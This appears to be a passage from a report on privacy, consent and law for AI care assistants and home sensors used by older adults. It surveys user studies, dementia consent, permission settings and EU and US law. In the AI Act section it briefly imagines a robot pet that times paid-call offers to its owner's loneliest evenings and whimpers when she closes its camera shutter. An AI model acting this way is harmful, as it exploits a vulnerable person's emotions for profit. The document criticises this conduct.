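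The cards may have created some concerns as well as revealing existing ones, and they also made people more accepting. One man thought Amazon should not be told when he used Alexa. When the researcher asked what he would think if this information helped Amazon make a better product, he said Amazon could have it if it asked him first. A well-chosen sentence on a company's consent screen could presumably sway people in the same way.

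Five participants are too few to show how common these beliefs are. The cards also left out images and posture, and none named a relative as a recipient of the data. Other older adults would probably also find the exercise tiring. One participant called it "worse than going to school", and another needed a second call to finish, although it covered only four kinds of data. A settings page with dozens of switches would give people like them little real control. The researchers conclude that the defaults should already match what people expect.

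### Comfort with different recipients

A much larger study used similar cards. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited online 80 people aged 65 to 80. Over three days, the participants talked to an AI care assistant called ARC about their mood, memory, exercise, social life and past. They also rated how comfortable they would be with ARC using seven kinds of data to personalise its support, and with ARC sharing that data with a clinician or a care partner, such as a relative or home aide.

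| Average comfort (1 = very uncomfortable, 7 = very comfortable) | Used by ARC | Shared with clinicians | Shared with care partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic information | 5.84 | 5.76 | 6.06 |
| Time-based activity data | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.06 |
| Data from wearables | 5.50 | 5.60 | 5.25 |
| AI-written summaries | 5.58 | 5.50 | 5.06 |
| Chat history | 5.59 | 5.34 | 4.79 |
| Voice recordings | 5.21 | 5.00 | 4.50 |
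| Reminiscences | 5.04 | 4.14 | 4.59 |

Every average comfort rating was above the midpoint of 4, but people varied widely, especially about care partners. The standard deviation for sharing voice recordings with them was 2.1 points, so many people must have been well below the midpoint. Participants were less comfortable giving care partners the full chat history than a summary, which supports sending a daughter a short message instead of the full record. Reminiscences and basic facts about themselves were the only data participants would rather share with a care partner than with a clinician.

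These ratings do not show that older people trust AI more than their families. Participants rated sharing on the second day and ARC's own use of the data on the third, when they knew the system better. They also rated the sharing of reminiscences before the session about their past. More importantly, the cards listed "the AI" as a recipient, an idea that the Privacy Cards study treats as a misconception. Viranda's team had told participants that only the researchers could access their data. With a commercial product, "used by the AI" could mean used by a company.

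The ratings were hypothetical, none concerned cameras, and nearly nine in ten participants had already used a chatbot. Still, the ratings differed between recipients, which supports the researchers' recommendation of separate permissions that people can revise. For example, someone could let the assistant use her sleep data but keep it out of the summaries sent to her care partner.

### Mothers, daughters and sons

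Older adults who are comfortable with an unnamed "care partner" seeing their data may not be comfortable with a particular son seeing it. In *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, Berridge and Wetle (2019) interviewed ten mothers and, separately, an adult child of each. The mothers lived alone, received Meals on Wheels and had several chronic conditions. The interviewer described location tracking, motion sensors and 24-hour web cameras, and asked what each person thought of them.

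Six mothers and seven children were open to location tracking, now or in future. Three mothers and six children were open to motion sensors, and one mother and seven children were open to cameras. Whenever a mother and child disagreed, the child wanted the technology. Three children who were already considering a camera said it would not affect their mother's privacy at all, but their mothers strongly opposed cameras, mainly because of privacy.

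The two generations defined privacy similarly, as not being watched and not having to explain oneself, but the mothers gave examples of what they would lose. One would be afraid to take something from the refrigerator that she was not supposed to eat. Many wanted to decide for themselves whether to tell their children about a romance, and one of them told the interviewer that she was in love.

All ten children doubted that their mothers would understand the technologies, but every mother could say what information each technology collected, who would receive it and how. Seven children thought full understanding was unimportant. Nine were confident they could persuade their mothers, and one said, "I could get her to do anything I wanted". A mother who consents under such persuasion may be doing little more than giving in.

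These mothers' good understanding is consistent with the confusion in the Privacy Cards study because the questions were different. The mothers had just heard a short description of data going from them to their child, while the Echo users had to work out for themselves which companies were involved. A plain explanation can evidently help if it names everyone who receives the data. But the sample of mothers was small, and Meals on Wheels had invited only women who showed no signs of cognitive decline.

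An assistant could also try to persuade an older person to give consent. *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants* (Singh and Martin-Hammond, 2026) describes workshops with nine older adults and caregivers. The caregivers wanted help persuading older people to accept care, and one imagined Harrison Ford recommending adult diapers. An assistant should not use a trusted voice to win consent for its own sensors.

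One possible compromise is to show adult children less detail about their parents. Li, Katsuragawa and Wallace (2026), in *A Glimpse, Not a Gaze*, propose replacing video with simple sketches drawn by generative AI. In their planned ten-day study, older adults and their adult children will report three or four times a day what they are doing, their mood and whether they are free to talk. Each person will then see a sketch that matches their answers, and decide whether to share it and whether to receive a similar one from the other. Afterwards, they will sort the sketches into groups such as "Happy to Share" and "Never Share".

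The project has published its design but no results. It uses no camera. The researchers prepare the sketches in advance, and the participants' own reports determine which one appears. The project could therefore show what families are willing to exchange, but not whether a sensor can choose the right sketch or how people feel about a sensor monitoring them to do so. Its best feature may be that the parent approves each picture and can ask for one back.

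### Staying at home and staying in charge

Adult children often have a good reason to want monitoring. Their parent wants to stay at home, and they worry about the parent's safety there. If a fall alert makes a daughter confident enough to stop suggesting a care home, her mother may gain more freedom than she loses. Some mothers in the study of pairs said that location tracking would make them feel freer to go out. Berridge and Wetle also cite a review which concluded that older adults will give up privacy to keep living independently.

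The weak point in this argument is its assumption that monitoring determines whether someone stays at home or leaves. None of the studies of consent and sharing described here measured that. Fetterolf (2025) points out that remote monitoring also benefits others, including understaffed care homes and the companies that sell the technology. A family should be able to say what the daughter would do differently if she received the data. If she would do nothing differently, the monitoring mostly serves to calm her.

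The case against monitoring is that an observed person can remain at home and still lose control of her life there. The risks listed in Berridge (2021) include that people will change their behaviour to meet others' expectations, and that insurers could use data about risky habits to raise premiums or refuse cover. A mother who no longer dared to open the refrigerator would still live at home, but she would have lost some of her independence. Her independence depends on her privacy, so she cannot trade one for the other.

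Some people also want to take risks. When Steven Blum's family began to worry that his 86-year-old father would fall, a friend told him, "When I'm old, I'd like the right to fall down". Blum now monitors his father from 5,000 miles away with Sensi, an AI device that picks up coughs, toilet flushes and scraps of conversation in the home. In an essay summarised by Rowlands (2026) for Longreads, Blum asks whether a man of that age can fully understand what he has agreed to.

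People may also accept monitoring and still be uneasy about it. Berridge and Wetle cite a study of in-home monitoring in which acceptance was high, but 60% of users had concerns about privacy or security, and these concerns had increased after a year. This fits the definition of control in Berridge and colleagues' *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* (2022) as a continuing ability to decide what a system collects and who receives it, which a signature on the day of installation does not provide.

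An older adult's hope of staying at home might justify a fall alert, but it cannot justify sending their daughter information from lean detection, so the two need separate decisions.

### Whom should the assistant serve as memory fails?

In *Dynamic Agent Affiliation*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked who an AI agent should work for when an older person and a caregiver want different things. They interviewed 18 healthy older adults, and ten people in early cognitive decline together with their caregivers. Each session used some of 25 storyboards. In one, an agent goes with a woman to a medical appointment, and her son later asks it what happened.

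Participants expected the agent to work for the older person at first, then increasingly for the caregivers as her memory declined. Healthy people wanted it to decide as they themselves would, while those already in decline preferred it to decide as their caregivers would, partly because they worried about being a burden. People without children were more willing to hand control to the agent, which leaves open who would check on it.

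A follow-up paper, *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025), found less agreement about who should be in charge. Caregivers wanted to control the agent because they felt ultimately responsible, while most participants with memory impairment wanted the agent to take part openly in decisions about their health. One of these participants described a family meeting about the personal side, then a second meeting with "the bot" present.

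Older adults may not want all their caregivers to see the same information. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2025) reports interviews with ten pairs, each made up of an older adult in cognitive decline and an informal caregiver. The older adults gave different tasks to different people, and did not tell their adult children about all the care they were receiving. An assistant that sent everyone the same summary would reveal what they had chosen to keep private. The interviews also suggest that guilt can make people willing to share, since many participants had given up everyday tasks rather than ask for more help.

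A gradual change of loyalty also needs a trigger. Chang's team leaves measures for detecting the right moment to future work. If the display took these measurements, it would have to monitor a woman's mind to decide when to stop taking her instructions. A conversation that includes her and, if necessary, someone outside the family is a safer trigger.

### Consent when memory is failing

A person diagnosed with dementia may still be able to decide about a sensor. Clinicians generally assess capacity for one decision at a time. They ask whether the person can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to use it, weigh it up and communicate a choice. A woman might be able to decide about a display that detects leaning, since she can lean and see what happens, but not about sending data to a clinic, where the consequences are months away.

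The check in the study of mothers and children is easy to adapt. After a short explanation, she is asked to say in her own words what the display measures, who receives the information and how they get it, and then to show how she would stop it. If she struggles, the explanation may be at fault, so it is worth trying again with the display in front of her, at a time of day when she is usually alert.

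An older person can also make some choices in advance. The University of Washington's *Let's Talk Tech* helps people with memory problems and their families decide together about home technology. It draws on advance care planning, in which people record the treatment they would want if they became unable to say. FindATrial's *A tool to help families make decisions about technology use* describes a randomised trial of the tool with a planned 240 participants. An earlier pilot had no comparison group, so the trial should better show whether using the tool leaves families more prepared.

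An older adult's advance choice about a display should name the data and who may receive it. "My daughter may get fall alerts, but nobody may watch me in the kitchen" is much more useful than "I agree to monitoring". The choice should also cover what happens if the older adult later objects. Nobody can give meaningful advance consent to a feature that does not exist yet, so a software update that adds a feature should prompt a new decision.

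Someone who understood the display on Monday may have forgotten it by Friday, so they also need to give repeated assent. Assent is a sign that they are still willing, even if they can no longer give full consent. A carer can point to the display from time to time, say what it does and ask if it should stay on. Covering the camera, avoiding the chair or becoming upset near the screen all count as objections. A person should watch for these signs, because expression-recognition software often misreads older faces.

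If an older woman objects to lean detection, her carers should turn it off even if she agreed to it earlier, since she loses only a convenience. The decision is harder with a fall alert. If she accepted it in advance but now finds the sensor frightening, her carers might first try a less noticeable sensor or a wearable button. Hiding the sensor from her would stop her objecting without addressing her fear.

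When an older adult cannot make a particular decision, someone else may have to make it for her. Who has that authority depends on whom she has appointed and on the law, which a later section covers. Being her daughter, paying for the display or knowing the password does not by itself give someone that authority. The person deciding should consider what she would have wanted, but relatives can be poor judges of this. In a study of 266 people with mild to moderate dementia and their caregivers, cited by Berridge and Wetle, the caregivers consistently underestimated how much the person with dementia cared about autonomy, control and three other values. A daughter who would also receive the data has a further reason to get a second opinion.

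### Visitors, spouses and care workers

A posture sensor also picks up people who have not agreed to it. One of the Echo users had visitors who talked to her device, and Amazon let the account holder hear snippets of what anyone said to it. Caregivers in Singh and Martin-Hammond's workshops suggested that an assistant respond only to registered voices. This would stop a visitor from asking it about the owner's health, but the device would still have to analyse the visitor's voice to reject it.

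A simpler solution for a lean detector is to have the software count the people in view, without identifying them, and stop detecting leans when there is more than one. The owner would then use a button while her friend is there. A spouse who lives in the home needs more than this because he would be in view every day. He should have his own say before anyone installs the display, and neither partner can consent for the other.

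Care workers are in the weakest position to refuse because the home is their workplace. A worker who dislikes the sensor may have to accept it or lose the shift. Even if the family bought it only for conversation, the sensor could record when she arrives, how long she stays and how she lifts her client. The record might protect her against a false accusation or expose abuse, but a family that wants it for those reasons is monitoring her and should tell her so. A report on AI in home care from the US Administration for Community Living (ACL) calls for safeguards and a meaningful say for care workers in how these tools are designed and used.

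The agency should tell workers about the display before their first visit, explain what it records and let them close the shutter during washing or dressing. It should also agree not to use the data to discipline them. A worker who objects should be able to ask for another placement without penalty.

### A permission table for one display

The example below is for a woman who lives alone, can make her own decisions and has a kitchen display with a depth camera aimed at her usual chair. The entries are practical judgements based on the evidence above, and no product is known to offer all of them. Whoever manages the account for her should have a separate login that does not give access to her history. Pausing a data flow should not notify her daughter, because "camera off at 9 pm" is itself information about her evening.

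| Data flow | Recipient | Purpose | Conditions | How to pause or revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth images and joint positions | Software on the display | Detecting a lean | They stay on the device, which deletes them within two seconds | Close the shutter, or switch lean detection off |
| Her usual posture | Software on the display | Telling a lean from the way she normally sits | Each new measurement replaces the last | Press "forget my posture" |
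| Speech after a lean | The maker's servers | Answering her request | The screen first shows that it is listening; the maker deletes the audio after answering | Mute the microphone, or go back to the wake button |
| Number of activations a day | The woman and anyone she asks for help | Finding out how many are false | A total without times, for the first four weeks | Stop the count and delete it |
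| Fall alert in words | Her daughter, then a neighbour | Getting help | She has agreed to a view that includes the floor; the display first asks if she is all right | Cancel by voice or button, or remove a contact |
| Whether she has been near the display today | Nobody, unless she later chooses her daughter | Reassurance | Off by default; if she turns it on, she decides again each month | Switch it off without notifying her daughter |
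| Latest measurement of her usual posture | Her physiotherapist | Treating back pain | She requests each report and reads it first | Send no more reports; the clinic may have to keep earlier ones |
| Number of people in view | Software on the display | Stopping lean detection when she has company | It identifies nobody and stores nothing | Anyone in the room may close the shutter |
| Any recording or measurement | The maker's staff | Training software | Off unless she agrees separately | Withdraw, and ask the maker to delete copies and say what it cannot remove |

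## Checking the system against the law

A robot pet on an older woman's kitchen table might film her face with a camera in its nose, measure how she strokes it with pressure fabric under its fur, and use software to combine the two into a label for her mood. Each evening it might send her daughter a message such as "Your mother seemed low today". The mother's agreement does not settle whether the maker may sell such a robot, or what the maker owes her and her visitors. Both questions depend more on what the software infers from the sensor data and who runs the system than on which sensors it uses.

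### Emotion recognition under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risks. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

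The robot's face readings clearly count as biometric data. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list facial expressions, body postures and movements as biometric data when a system infers emotions from them. The data do not have to identify anyone, because lawmakers left that requirement out of the AI Act's definition.

The draft is less clear about touch. It includes repeated motions and the "associated rhythmic timings or pressures of body features", and gives signatures, gait and keystrokes as examples. It does not mention stroking an object, but stroking is also a repeated motion with a rhythm and a pressure. A maker could reasonably argue that a single pat on a switch is not characteristic of anybody, but that argument is weak for software that distinguishes a tense squeeze from an absent-minded one.

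Under Recital 18, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, detecting obvious expressions, gestures or movements does not count as emotion recognition unless a system uses them to infer emotions. The Commission's draft widens this condition to "emotions or intentions". The lean detector infers that a woman wants to talk, so under the draft it could count as emotion recognition even though it only replaces a wake word. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission also interprets the Act's workplace ban as covering intentions, although the ban mentions only emotions.

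The contrary reading is that a deliberate gesture is a command, like pressing a button, and that the recital's exception stops applying only when a system infers emotions. A designer can strengthen this argument by letting the woman choose a gesture and having the assistant respond to nothing else. Software that interprets leans she makes without thinking is harder to defend.

The same distinction could change the evening message. In the draft's example, a broadcaster counts how often its presenters smile, which is not emotion recognition. A message that the mother smiled nine times and stroked the robot for 20 minutes might therefore fall outside the definition, unlike one saying she "seemed low". Her daughter could still interpret the message, and is better placed to do so than the software because she knows her mother. But if the maker advertised the count as a guide to mood, the robot's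 purpose would again be to infer emotion. Calling the mood an "attitude" would not take the system outside the definition either.

### The workplace ban and the care worker

The Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban therefore does not stop the robot from inferring the woman's emotions in her own kitchen. Under the Commission's draft, emotion recognition outside those two settings is high-risk but not prohibited.

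A home becomes a workplace when a care worker arrives. If an agency supplies the robot and its camera labels the worker's face as irritable, the agency has a weak case for calling this home use. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* argues that organisations using these systems need safeguards to prevent the detection of workers' emotional states. The simplest safeguard is to stop reading moods whenever a second person is in view. A care home that reads its residents' faces has the same problem all day, because staff are constantly on camera.

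### High-risk, with the main duties postponed

Annex III of the Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use. The draft guidelines give an example that closely resembles the robot, a smart watch that measures voice and heart rate to tell its wearer whether she is sad or bored. The watch is high-risk even if only the wearer receives the result, so stopping the messages to the daughter would not change the robot's classification. Companions that work only through language are not specifically listed, but they can become high-risk if their makers intend them to infer emotions from a voice or a video call.

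A maker can sometimes avoid the classification by showing that its system performs only a minor task, such as sorting files. This exemption does not apply to a system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of them such as their health or behaviour. A nightly judgement of a woman's mood is hard to describe as anything other than profiling. The maker also cannot divide the robot into a face module, a touch module and a message writer and claim an exemption for each, because connected parts are assessed as one system under the draft. Having the daughter check each message does not change the classification.

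Detecting pain or fatigue is not emotion recognition, because these are physical states. But a separate entry in the Annex covers systems that use biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics, including health. The draft's example is software that uses patients' gait to place them in early or advanced stages of a disease. A robot that classified its owner as "possibly frail" from her grip could fall under the same entry.

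Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records, allow human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy. Article 10 also requires data that represent the people the system is for. A maker that had tested its mood software only on young faces would struggle to meet this requirement, because such software often mistakes older people's neutral faces for sad or angry ones. Makers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise, which limits how early they can delete data. The logs need not contain pictures, so a designer should record when the software ran and whether it failed, not every expression it detected.

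None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier. It postponed the duties for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products already covered by EU product-safety law. That later date could apply if the maker sold the robot as a medical device that needed an outside assessment.

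The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. A family buying the robot this winter therefore cannot expect a certificate of compliance. Waiting for the deadline may not help with an older model, because the Act's high-risk duties generally apply to systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly.

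| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on workplace emotion recognition and on exploiting vulnerability | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| Duties to tell people about AI and emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Postponed |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Postponed |

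National authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, though Data Protection Report notes that enforcement can begin only where a country has set up its authority. The amending regulation also added bans that took effect on 2 December 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that these bans concern AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, so they do not affect the robot's mood readings.

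### Who has to tell her, and what the robot may not exploit

The maker must design the robot so that people know they are dealing with AI by the time they first interact with it. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that this duty covers care robots and robotic companion pets. The Act makes an exception where a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI, but a maker should not rely on this exception for someone with dementia, who may mistake a furry, breathing robot for a cat.

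The European Commission explains that deployers of emotion recognition systems, meaning those who use them under their own authority, have a separate duty to inform the people exposed to them, but the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A care agency that installs the robot must tell the woman and her visitors that the robot reads moods. If her daughter buys it instead, the daughter has no such duty, and it is unclear whether anybody does. A maker that runs the mood analysis on its own servers is arguably a deployer too, but it would probably reply that it only supplies the tool.

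Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* points out that giving the notice does not make the underlying use lawful. An organisation can often combine the notice with the one that data protection law requires, which would spare the woman a second document.

The Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability applies in every setting, including the home. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* mentions vulnerability due to age or disability. The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The maker need not have intended this.

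Suppose the robot detects that its owner is lonely and offers her a paid video call. An ordinary offer would probably not meet the conditions for a breach. The case would be much stronger if the robot timed its offers for her worst evenings and she spent her heating money on calls. A robot that whimpered whenever she closed its camera shutter would be manipulative, but a regulator might struggle to prove significant harm.

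### What the GDPR adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies in full to the maker. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including a mood label attached to a customer's account. It is less clear whether the label belongs to the "special categories" in Article 9, which a company may not process without a specific ground such as explicit consent.

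Under the GDPR, biometric data must "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person, a condition the AI Act's definition doesn't include. Article 9 of the GDPR is narrower still and covers biometric data only when it is used to identify someone uniquely. It covers a face template used to tell a woman from her sister, but not an ordinary photograph or a face scan used only to detect smiling. The smile scan can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act and still fall outside the GDPR's special category for biometrics.

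The mood label may still qualify as health data, which the GDPR defines to include data about mental health that "reveal information about his or her health status". One smile reveals almost nothing, but a month of messages reporting low mood reveals more, and a maker that promotes the robot as a way to notice depression has nearly conceded that the label is health data. The EU's Court of Justice has read Article 9 broadly, which weakens the best counterargument, that sadness is part of ordinary life and not a health status. In 2022 the court included data that reveal sensitive facts only indirectly. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so a false report of depression could still be covered.

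The GDPR's household exemption covers "purely personal or household" activity by individuals. It should cover the daughter reading the messages, and probably her forwarding one to her brother. It does not cover the maker, because the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. It does not cover a care agency either. In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court of Justice refused the exemption to a man whose home security camera filmed the public street. The exemption also may not cover a daughter who uses the robot to check on a paid care worker, since employing somebody is not obviously a purely personal activity.

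The GDPR makes several of the design choices in earlier sections legal duties. A company must collect only the data necessary for its purpose and keep them in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. The law sets no fixed period, so a company that keeps mood labels for six years has to explain why it needs them, and "to improve our services" would be a weak justification for keeping such a personal record. Privacy-protective settings must also be the default. Residents can request a copy of their data, which should include the labels as well as the recordings, and they must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

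Before launching the robot, the maker will almost certainly have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and the measures against them. European regulators published nine warning signs in 2017 and advised that two are usually enough to require an assessment. The robot shows at least four: sensitive data, vulnerable people, new technology and the evaluation of personal characteristics. The law does not oblige the maker to publish the assessment, but a care provider should not buy the robot without seeing at least a summary.

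The GDPR has no general rule on who may consent for an adult who can no longer decide. That depends on national law about guardians and powers of attorney, so a daughter consenting for her mother needs a document or court order that covers this kind of decision. The GDPR also does not protect the data of people who have died, although some countries have their own rules, so the owner's rights may end at her death. Her visitors keep their rights over recordings of themselves. The GDPR could also change, because the Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, including to the definition of personal data. Anyone relying on a fine point should check the current text.

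### Why HIPAA often does not apply

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, and whether its health privacy law, HIPAA, applies depends on who holds the information. HIPAA covers health insurers, clearing houses that process medical claims, healthcare providers that bill electronically, and the contractors that handle patient data for them. A company that sells a robot directly to a family usually falls outside these groups, even if the robot collects intimate data. If a daughter forwards the robot's mood report to her parent's clinic, HIPAA protects the clinic's copy but not hers or the one on the company's server.

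If a hospital or insurer supplies the robot and the maker handles patient data on its behalf, the two must sign a business associate agreement, a contract that binds the maker to HIPAA's rules. ElliQ's maker says HIPAA does not apply, but public reimbursement makes this worth checking. Payment from a health programme does not by itself determine whether HIPAA applies. That depends on what the maker does for the programme and whether it receives patient information to do it.

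### Illinois, Washington and the FTC

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act protects a short list of identifiers: retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of "hand or face geometry". A company must publish a retention policy, explain in writing what it collects and why, and obtain a signed release, which can be electronic. It must destroy the data once they have served their purpose or three years after the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. A six-year minimum retention period like ElliQ's would be too long for a face template.

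Mood software usually locates points on the eyes, brows and mouth, which looks very much like a scan of face geometry. The maker's best defence is that the word "identifier" implies data that can identify someone. A federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in *Zellmer v. Meta* in 2024. The argument against it is that the law's definition of biometric *information* includes the words "used to identify an individual", but its list of biometric *identifiers* does not. A cautious maker would obtain the release anyway, because people can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since August 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as a single violation for damages.

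Visitors make compliance difficult because the robot cannot get a neighbour's signature before it sees her face. The practical solution is for the robot to map only the faces of people who have enrolled. If the owner cannot sign for herself, Illinois law allows her "legally authorized representative" to sign the release.

Washington's My Health My Data Act was written for companies that HIPAA does not cover. It applies to information that is linked to a consumer and identifies her past, present or future physical or mental health status, including health information that software infers from other data. A nightly mood report fits this definition well. The maker needs the woman's consent to collect the data, unless they are necessary for a service she requested, and separate consent to share them, with a similar exception. If her son ordered the robot, it is doubtful that she requested the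 service. She can also require the company to delete her data, though it has up to six months to clear backups.

The Washington law has two gaps. It does not count people acting as employees as consumers, so it gives a care worker in the kitchen little protection. It also exempts government agencies, and contractors when they process data on an agency's behalf. A woman who receives a robot through a state programme might therefore have fewer rights under this law than a neighbour who bought one.

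The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices in any state. It would be deceptive for a company to promise that pictures stay on the device and then upload them. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC used these powers in its case against Ring, but customers cannot sue under them. The agency's Health Breach Notification Rule also requires makers of some health apps and devices not covered by HIPAA to notify users of a data breach, generally within 60 days. Breaches under this rule include hacks and a company's own unauthorised disclosures to advertisers.

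### Cameras in care homes

If the woman moves into a care home, state rules on cameras in residents' rooms may apply. Illinois and Minnesota allow a resident to install a camera with written consent, and any roommate must consent too. Residents and roommates can set conditions, such as turning the camera off while they dress. Illinois requires a sign at the door of the room. Other states have different rules or none, so the family should ask the home for its policy and check it against state law.

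Minnesota law also lets a representative consent for a resident if a medical professional finds that she cannot understand the consequences, but not if she has objected. The kind of objection described in the previous section therefore has legal force there.

Lawmakers wrote these rules for families who feared neglect and wanted to record it. Minnesota's rules cover devices that capture audio, video or both, so they could apply to a robot pet with a camera or microphone if the family uses it to monitor the room. Illinois's rules refer to a "fixed position" video camera or an audio recorder. A robot that moves around on its own might not count as a fixed-position camera, but the rules could still apply if its microphone records or transmits sound.

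### Do touch, gait and pressure fall through the gaps?

Remove the camera and microphone, and the robot has only pressure fabric. Its legal position now varies widely, although its purpose is the same.

| Law | Wording that decides it | Does it cover a record of how she strokes the robot? | Contrary reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics" | Probably, if software infers mood from it | The Commission's examples include keystrokes but not stroking |
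| GDPR, biometric data | "allow or confirm the unique identification" | Under Article 9, only if the purpose is to identify her | Detailed touch data can identify people even if the maker does not try to |
| GDPR, health data | "reveal information about his or her health status" | Yes, if it shows tremor or lasting low mood | Everyday moods are not a health status |
| Illinois biometric law | "hand or face geometry" | No, if it contains only force and rhythm | A dense sensor could record the outline of her hand |
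| Washington health data law | "physical or mental health status" | Yes, if software infers her health or mood | A brief response to a pat identifies no health status |
| Minnesota care-home law | "audio, video, or both" | No | None that is convincing |

Gait has stronger protection than touch because lawmakers and regulators have considered it. Washington's definition of biometric data includes gait patterns that contain identifying information, as well as keystrokes. The FTC's 2023 policy statement on biometric information gives gait as an example of "characteristic movements or gestures", and stroking a robot could reasonably count as one too. The statement is not a law, but it guides how the agency applies its powers. Illinois's biometric law omits gait, so it might not cover a pressure floor that recognised a woman by her footsteps, although it would cover a camera that recognised her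 face.

Laws that list particular body parts or recording devices have the clearest gap in covering touch data. Laws based on what the data can reveal are better suited to touch, though they leave more room for argument. Experiments in which software recognised people by their touch strengthen the argument that touch records can be identifying, but a maker could fairly reply that picking one woman out of 16 is not the same as identifying her uniquely. That reply would be weaker if the maker's own software stored a "touch signature" to tell her from her husband.

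A robot that responds to a gentle stroke and then deletes the sensor reading avoids most of these disputes, because it infers no mood and leaves no record to classify. A maker that wants to keep touch data should treat that data as sensitive everywhere, rather than build a separate version for Illinois.

### Duties and evidence

A family or care provider could reasonably request the evidence in the last column before buying. The AI Act and GDPR rows cover the European Union, and the other rows cover the United States.

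| Duty | Trigger | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that the robot is AI (AI Act) | It interacts directly with people | A notice she can understand at first use |
| Tell people that it reads emotions (AI Act) | An organisation uses it professionally | Notices for the resident, visitors and workers |
| Do not read workers' emotions (AI Act) | A care worker is in view, with no medical or safety exception | A demonstration that mood reading stops when a second person arrives |
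| Do not exploit vulnerability (AI Act) | The robot could distort her behaviour and cause significant harm | The maker's rules on sales prompts and on responses to being switched off |
| Meet the high-risk requirements (AI Act, from 2 December 2027) | The maker intends it to infer emotions from biometric data | A declaration of conformity and error rates for people over 70 |
| Obtain explicit consent or show another Article 9 ground (GDPR) | The data reveal health, or the maker uses biometrics to identify her | A dated record for each purpose, and a working way to withdraw |
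| Minimise data and limit retention (GDPR) | The maker processes any personal data | A deletion period and a reason for each kind of data |
| Assess the impact (GDPR) | The processing is likely to create a high risk | The assessment or a summary |
| Follow health privacy rules (HIPAA) | A clinic or insurer supplies the robot and the maker handles patient data for it | A signed business associate agreement |
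| Obtain a written release and publish a retention policy (Illinois) | The robot scans face or hand geometry | The signed release and the policy |
| Obtain consent to collect and separate consent to share (Washington) | The data identify her health status and no exception applies | Two separate consent records and a health data privacy policy |
| Keep privacy promises (FTC Act) | The maker makes a claim about its data practices | A test or audit that supports the claim |
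| Notify users of a breach (FTC rule) | A covered health device discloses data without authorisation | A written breach procedure |
| Follow care-home camera rules (state law) | A camera or microphone monitors a resident's room | Consent forms from the resident and any roommate, plus any required sign |
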